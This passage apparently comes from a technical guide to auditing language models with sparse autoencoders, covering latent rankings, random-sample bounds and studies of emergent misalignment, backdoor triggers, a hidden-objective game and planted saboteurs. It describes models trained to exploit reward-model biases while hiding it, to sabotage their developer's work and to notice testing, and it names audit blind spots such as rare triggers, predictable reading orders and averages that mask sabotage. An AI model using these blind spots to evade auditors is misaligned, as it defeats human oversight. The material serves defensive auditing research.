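| Energy | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Average effect | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

When it fires, the trigger latent is 20 times as strong as the comma latent and has 1,000 times the effect, but the comma latent has 100 times the energy and 40 times the average effect. If energy were inversely proportional to rank and the top latent had an energy of 10, the trigger latent would rank about 25,000th. An auditor who read 480 latents a week in that order would take a year to reach it.

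Ranking latents by their effect when they fire would put this latent near the top, but only if the sample contains the trigger. Even a sample of 10 million tokens would contain it only about ten times. Many other latents would also fire only a few times, and some of those would rank high by chance.

A better solution is to change the sample. In a set of transcripts where the trigger appears on one token in 1,000, the latent's energy would be 0.4, and it would rank about 25th if the other latents kept the same energies. To build such a sample, the auditor needs some transcripts in which the model behaved badly, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

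Reviewers can also look at training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE latents to search the data from the later training of Tulu 3, an open model, for accidental patterns. It found that maths prompts in a special format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the model's answers. This phrase is harmless, but the same method could find a dangerous trigger.

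### Rankings aimed at a question

An auditor usually has a more specific question than which latents are important in general. Different questions call for different rankings.

| Question | Rank latents by | What the auditor needs | What the ranking can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the latest training change? | Change in average strength between two versions | Both versions of the model | Behaviour that both versions share |
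| What is active when the model misbehaves? | Strength on suspect transcripts, compared with ordinary ones | Examples of misbehaviour | Causes that are active on both kinds of transcript |
| What makes the model do this? | Attribution to the behaviour | A named behaviour, with and without examples | Behaviour that nobody has named |

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is the best-documented use of a ranking by change. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in GPT-4o using an SAE with 2.1 million latents. Reading all of them at five minutes each would take 175,000 hours.

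The researchers measured each latent's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after training the model on bad advice, and ranked the latents by the increase. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, or about 0.05% of the dictionary, and graded the answers. They then tested the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment at 15 different strengths and kept the best ten for close study.

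The ten latents were at positions 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 in the ranking by change. A person reading down that ranking without steering would have reached four of them in the first 100 latents and nine in the first 480. The strongest, at position 10, represented a toxic character, and several others represented sarcasm. These figures overstate the true recall at budget because the researchers tested no latents below position 1,000.

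The ranking used prompts known to bring out the misalignment, and an auditor looking for unknown problems wouldn't have such prompts. When the researchers measured the changes on the training data instead, the toxic latent and three of the sarcastic ones were still in the top 100. They caution that this was a relatively easy case, because the training was brief and narrow and the bad behaviour was obvious.

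Ranking latents only by how much they increased leaves out those that decreased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose strength fell most after the same kind of training. Several represented a helpful assistant, and these also causally influenced whether the model behaved well.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the top 200 latents in each direction and corrects for the subject of the training data. Training a model on bad medical advice strengthens latents for medicine as well as latents for malice, so the researchers trained a second model on good medical advice and compared the two. If a medical latent rose by 0.50 in the first model and 0.48 in the second, and a malice latent rose by 0.10 and 0.01, the medical latent would rank first by raw increase, but the malice latent would rank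 first by the difference between the models (0.09, against 0.02 for the medical latent).

Even then, a latent that changes needn't cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) ranked latents by their estimated effect on a named behaviour. They collected pairs of answers from one model to the same prompt, one showing the behaviour and one not. For each latent, they used gradient attribution to estimate how much it raised the probability of each answer, then took the difference. Suppose one latent has attributions of 0.30 for the bad answer and 0.28 for the good one, and another has 0.10 and −0.05. The first raises the probability of both answers by similar amounts, while the second favours the bad one, so the second ranks higher.

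They tried this on a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs, and on one that sometimes agreed with users when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, they steered models with the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by change. The attribution list contained more latents that could increase or reduce the behaviour, and its latents had a larger average effect. The same latent, associated with provocative language, ranked first by attribution in both cases. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable agreement by 40% in the second.

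These results agree with the ranking comparisons in the previous section, but attribution can't replace a ranking by change when the auditor has no particular behaviour in mind. A reasonable plan is to start with the ranking by change, form a suspicion from the first latents, collect paired answers that show the suspected behaviour, and use the remaining reads on the ranking by attribution.

The number of latents worth finding also depends on the dictionary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trained one dictionary on the activations of two model versions. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, it apparently found a single latent that combined several misaligned behaviours, whereas the OpenAI researchers had found separate latents. An auditor who finds one latent might get the same warning whether there was one to find or ten, but recall would be 100% in the first case and 10% in the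 second. Counting the behaviours found instead of the latents avoids this problem.

### Reading a random sample of the rest

Reading only the top of a ranking gives no evidence about the rest of it. To get some evidence, the auditor can read the top 400 latents and then 80 chosen at random from the other 65,136. If a share p of those others matter, the chance that all 80 random reads miss them is about (1 − p)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates this value of p by dividing 3 by the number of reads, which gives 3.75%.

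If none of the 80 latents matters, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3.75% of the unranked remainder matters. That still allows about 2,400 latents. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Random reads with no finding | Upper limit on the share | Latents still allowed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | about 2,400 | 7 |
| 480 | 0.63% | about 400 | 40 |
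| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 65 | 250 |

Ruling out even ten remaining latents that matter would take about 16,900 random reads, or 1,400 hours. The limits also assume that the reader recognises every latent that matters. If the reader recognises only 80% of them, 80 reads are equivalent to 64 perfect reads, and the limit rises to 4.7%, or about 3,050 latents.

Random reads are a poor way to find rare latents. In the example with one screener, moving 80 reads from the flagged list to a random sample lowers the expected number of rare latents found from 5.8 to 4.8. The random sample has less than a 1% chance of finding any that remain.

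The sample is more useful as a check on the ranking. If 2 of the 80 random latents mattered, the best estimate would be that 2.5% of the remainder, or about 1,600 latents, also matter. The 95% interval would run from about 200 to 5,700, and even 200 would be far more than the auditor had expected. If only five of the top 400 had mattered, a rate of 1.25%, the ranking might be no better than chance, and the auditor should try another ranking before reading further down the list.

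How well a random sample works depends on what the auditor samples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for responses in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, had another model describe the activation at each token in words, and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. On a blackmail scenario, this flagged fewer responses than reading what the model had written. The researchers think this happened because the model's remarks about testing filled only a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens. If such remarks take up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss them about 60% of the time.

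A fixed order that other people know also shows in advance which components will go unread.

### The hidden-objective game

The best-known test of auditing methods is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers trained a model on made-up documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

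The AI investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, which suggests that an auditor should divide the budget among several independent lines of inquiry. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were essential to the investigator's success.

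Which latents the dictionary contained mattered more than their order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data left out the made-up documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried a method without a fixed dictionary. In their natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. It recovers 60% to 80% of the variance. In a new version of the game, investigators with this tool found the root cause more often than those with other tools, and could do so without access to the incriminating documents. The descriptions contain many false details, so the researchers trust general themes that recur over several tokens more than specific claims. Descriptions of activations from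 just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

An ordinary SAE may still help if the auditor uses the right ranking. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a public SAE that hadn't been trained on the documents. They summed each latent's activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn across all the prompts in one of their training sets, then looked at the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of them fired when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films.

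Reading 20 latents at five minutes each takes less than two hours. But an outside auditor might not have the researchers' prompts, which came from the data they used to train the behaviour. In the original Llama model, the latent fired mainly on scientific and technical text, so the texts that activated it most would not have clearly suggested reward models. The researchers didn't run an audit, and they say they don't know whether the latent would have helped an auditing team.

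### Cases where simpler methods did as well

A simpler method, which needs no SAE, did better on the same rebuilt model. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the original and rebuilt models gave to every possible next token. At each position in a collection of ordinary text, they listed the tokens whose scores had risen most from the original to the rebuilt model, then ranked tokens by how often they were listed. They suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts and keeping the top 100 tokens, which an auditor could read in minutes.

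The resulting list included tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Several versions of "AI" were at the top, "Kotlin" (a programming language) was fifth and "chocolate" was eighth. But the researchers matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. Someone who saw "chocolate" might think of testing recipes, but few people who saw "math" would guess that the model had learned to reassure users that math can be difficult.

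This ranking also depends on how often something happens, so it has the same weakness with rare triggers as a ranking by energy. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and tokens for colours appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. They found another bias, about writing probabilities as odds, when they used maths problems. Running the method on several kinds of text takes little compute and covers more behaviours than reading further down a single list.

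*AuditBench* compared more tools, with an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, and counted a run as successful if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only have ordinary conversations with the target model. The best tool used a second language model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

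The SAE tool ran 50 generic prompts and showed the 50 strongest latents at each token, after removing tokens whose latents had no common theme. This ranks latents more by general activity than by relevance to a question, so the result is only weak evidence against SAEs with better rankings. The tool did help with some models that opposed AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 of 16 with the SAE tool, and 14 or 15 of 16 with each of three other tools.

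Reading can also take time away from better methods. When the investigator had summaries of earlier test conversations, it succeeded in 30.9% of runs, less often than with no extra tool. In the runs where it read the summaries, it asked the target model about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the summaries. Stronger investigators may use the same tools better, but people can make the same mistake with a long list of latents.

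Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways to compare models using only their answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model read pairs of answers and summarised the recurring differences. In the second, a separate model with an SAE processed the answers, and the researchers ranked the SAE's latents by how much more often they fired on one model's answers than on the other's. The differences found by the two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the first method usually described behaviour, while the second often described punctuation or particular words.

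Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice also gave harmful advice in general, although it did so on only 3.4% of the new prompts. Only the plain comparison detected that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The model's answers to these prompts almost never revealed the assumption, so there was little to rank.

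An auditor with 40 hours should compare outputs first. This takes little reading, and the results can help the auditor choose the prompts for ranking latents. Reading the latents is most likely to be worth the time when the auditor suspects something that the model's answers don't show.

### When averages hid two saboteurs

The same problem with averages can arise when reviewing transcripts. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts and scored each one for several kinds of bad behaviour. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to decide, which would have allowed less than four seconds per transcript to read them all.

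The average scores and the agent's summary report exposed only one saboteur. The other two had clear examples of sabotage in their transcripts, but their averages were no worse than those of the harmless models, which also misbehaved in minor ways. A few high scores can barely change an average. For example, if 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04.

The researcher sorted the transcripts by score, read some of the highest, and identified all five models correctly. One of the most useful scores was for bizarre behaviour, which has no direct connection with sabotage. Reading the top few transcripts on each of several scores helps protect against a poor choice of score, and the same approach works for latents. The researchers didn't train these models to avoid detection, so it is less clear how well the audit would do against a model that hides its sabotage.

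### What to report

If an auditor reports only that they "reviewed the top 480 latents," readers lack most of the information they need to judge the audit. A complete report includes at least the following entries.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Ranking used | The measure, the texts or prompts, the layer, and any screener with its estimated sensitivity and false-alarm rate |
| Share reviewed by count | For example, 480 of 65,536 latents, or 0.7% |
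| Share reviewed by variance | The reviewed latents' share of the dictionary's total energy, or the variance they reconstruct |
| Share reviewed by effect | The effect of ablating all the reviewed latents together, compared with ablating the whole dictionary, and the output measured |
| Rank stability | The top-k overlap with a second sample and, if possible, a second seed |
| Random-sample result | For example, none of 80, so at most about 3.75% of the other 65,136 |
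| What the dictionary fails to reconstruct | The unexplained variance outside the dominant component, and the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstructions replace the activations |

The three shares can differ widely. Reviewing only component A of the toy layer would cover 33% of the components and 92% of the variance, but only 0.4% of the mean squared change in the output. Measuring the share by effect requires ablating components together, because ablating them one at a time misses components that can substitute for each other.

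Rank stability matters most near the cutoff. One of OpenAI's ten persona latents ranked 401st, so an auditor who read only the top 400 would have missed it, but a slightly different set of prompts could have moved it above the cutoff.

If the auditor tested the procedure on planted behaviours, the report should also give the recall at budget, the number of behaviours and how they were planted.

The last entry in the table limits all the others, because the shares, the overlap and the random sample describe only the latents in the dictionary. One SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B left a third of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained. An SAE like this may have no latent for the behaviour in question, so the auditor could read all 65,536 latents without finding it.
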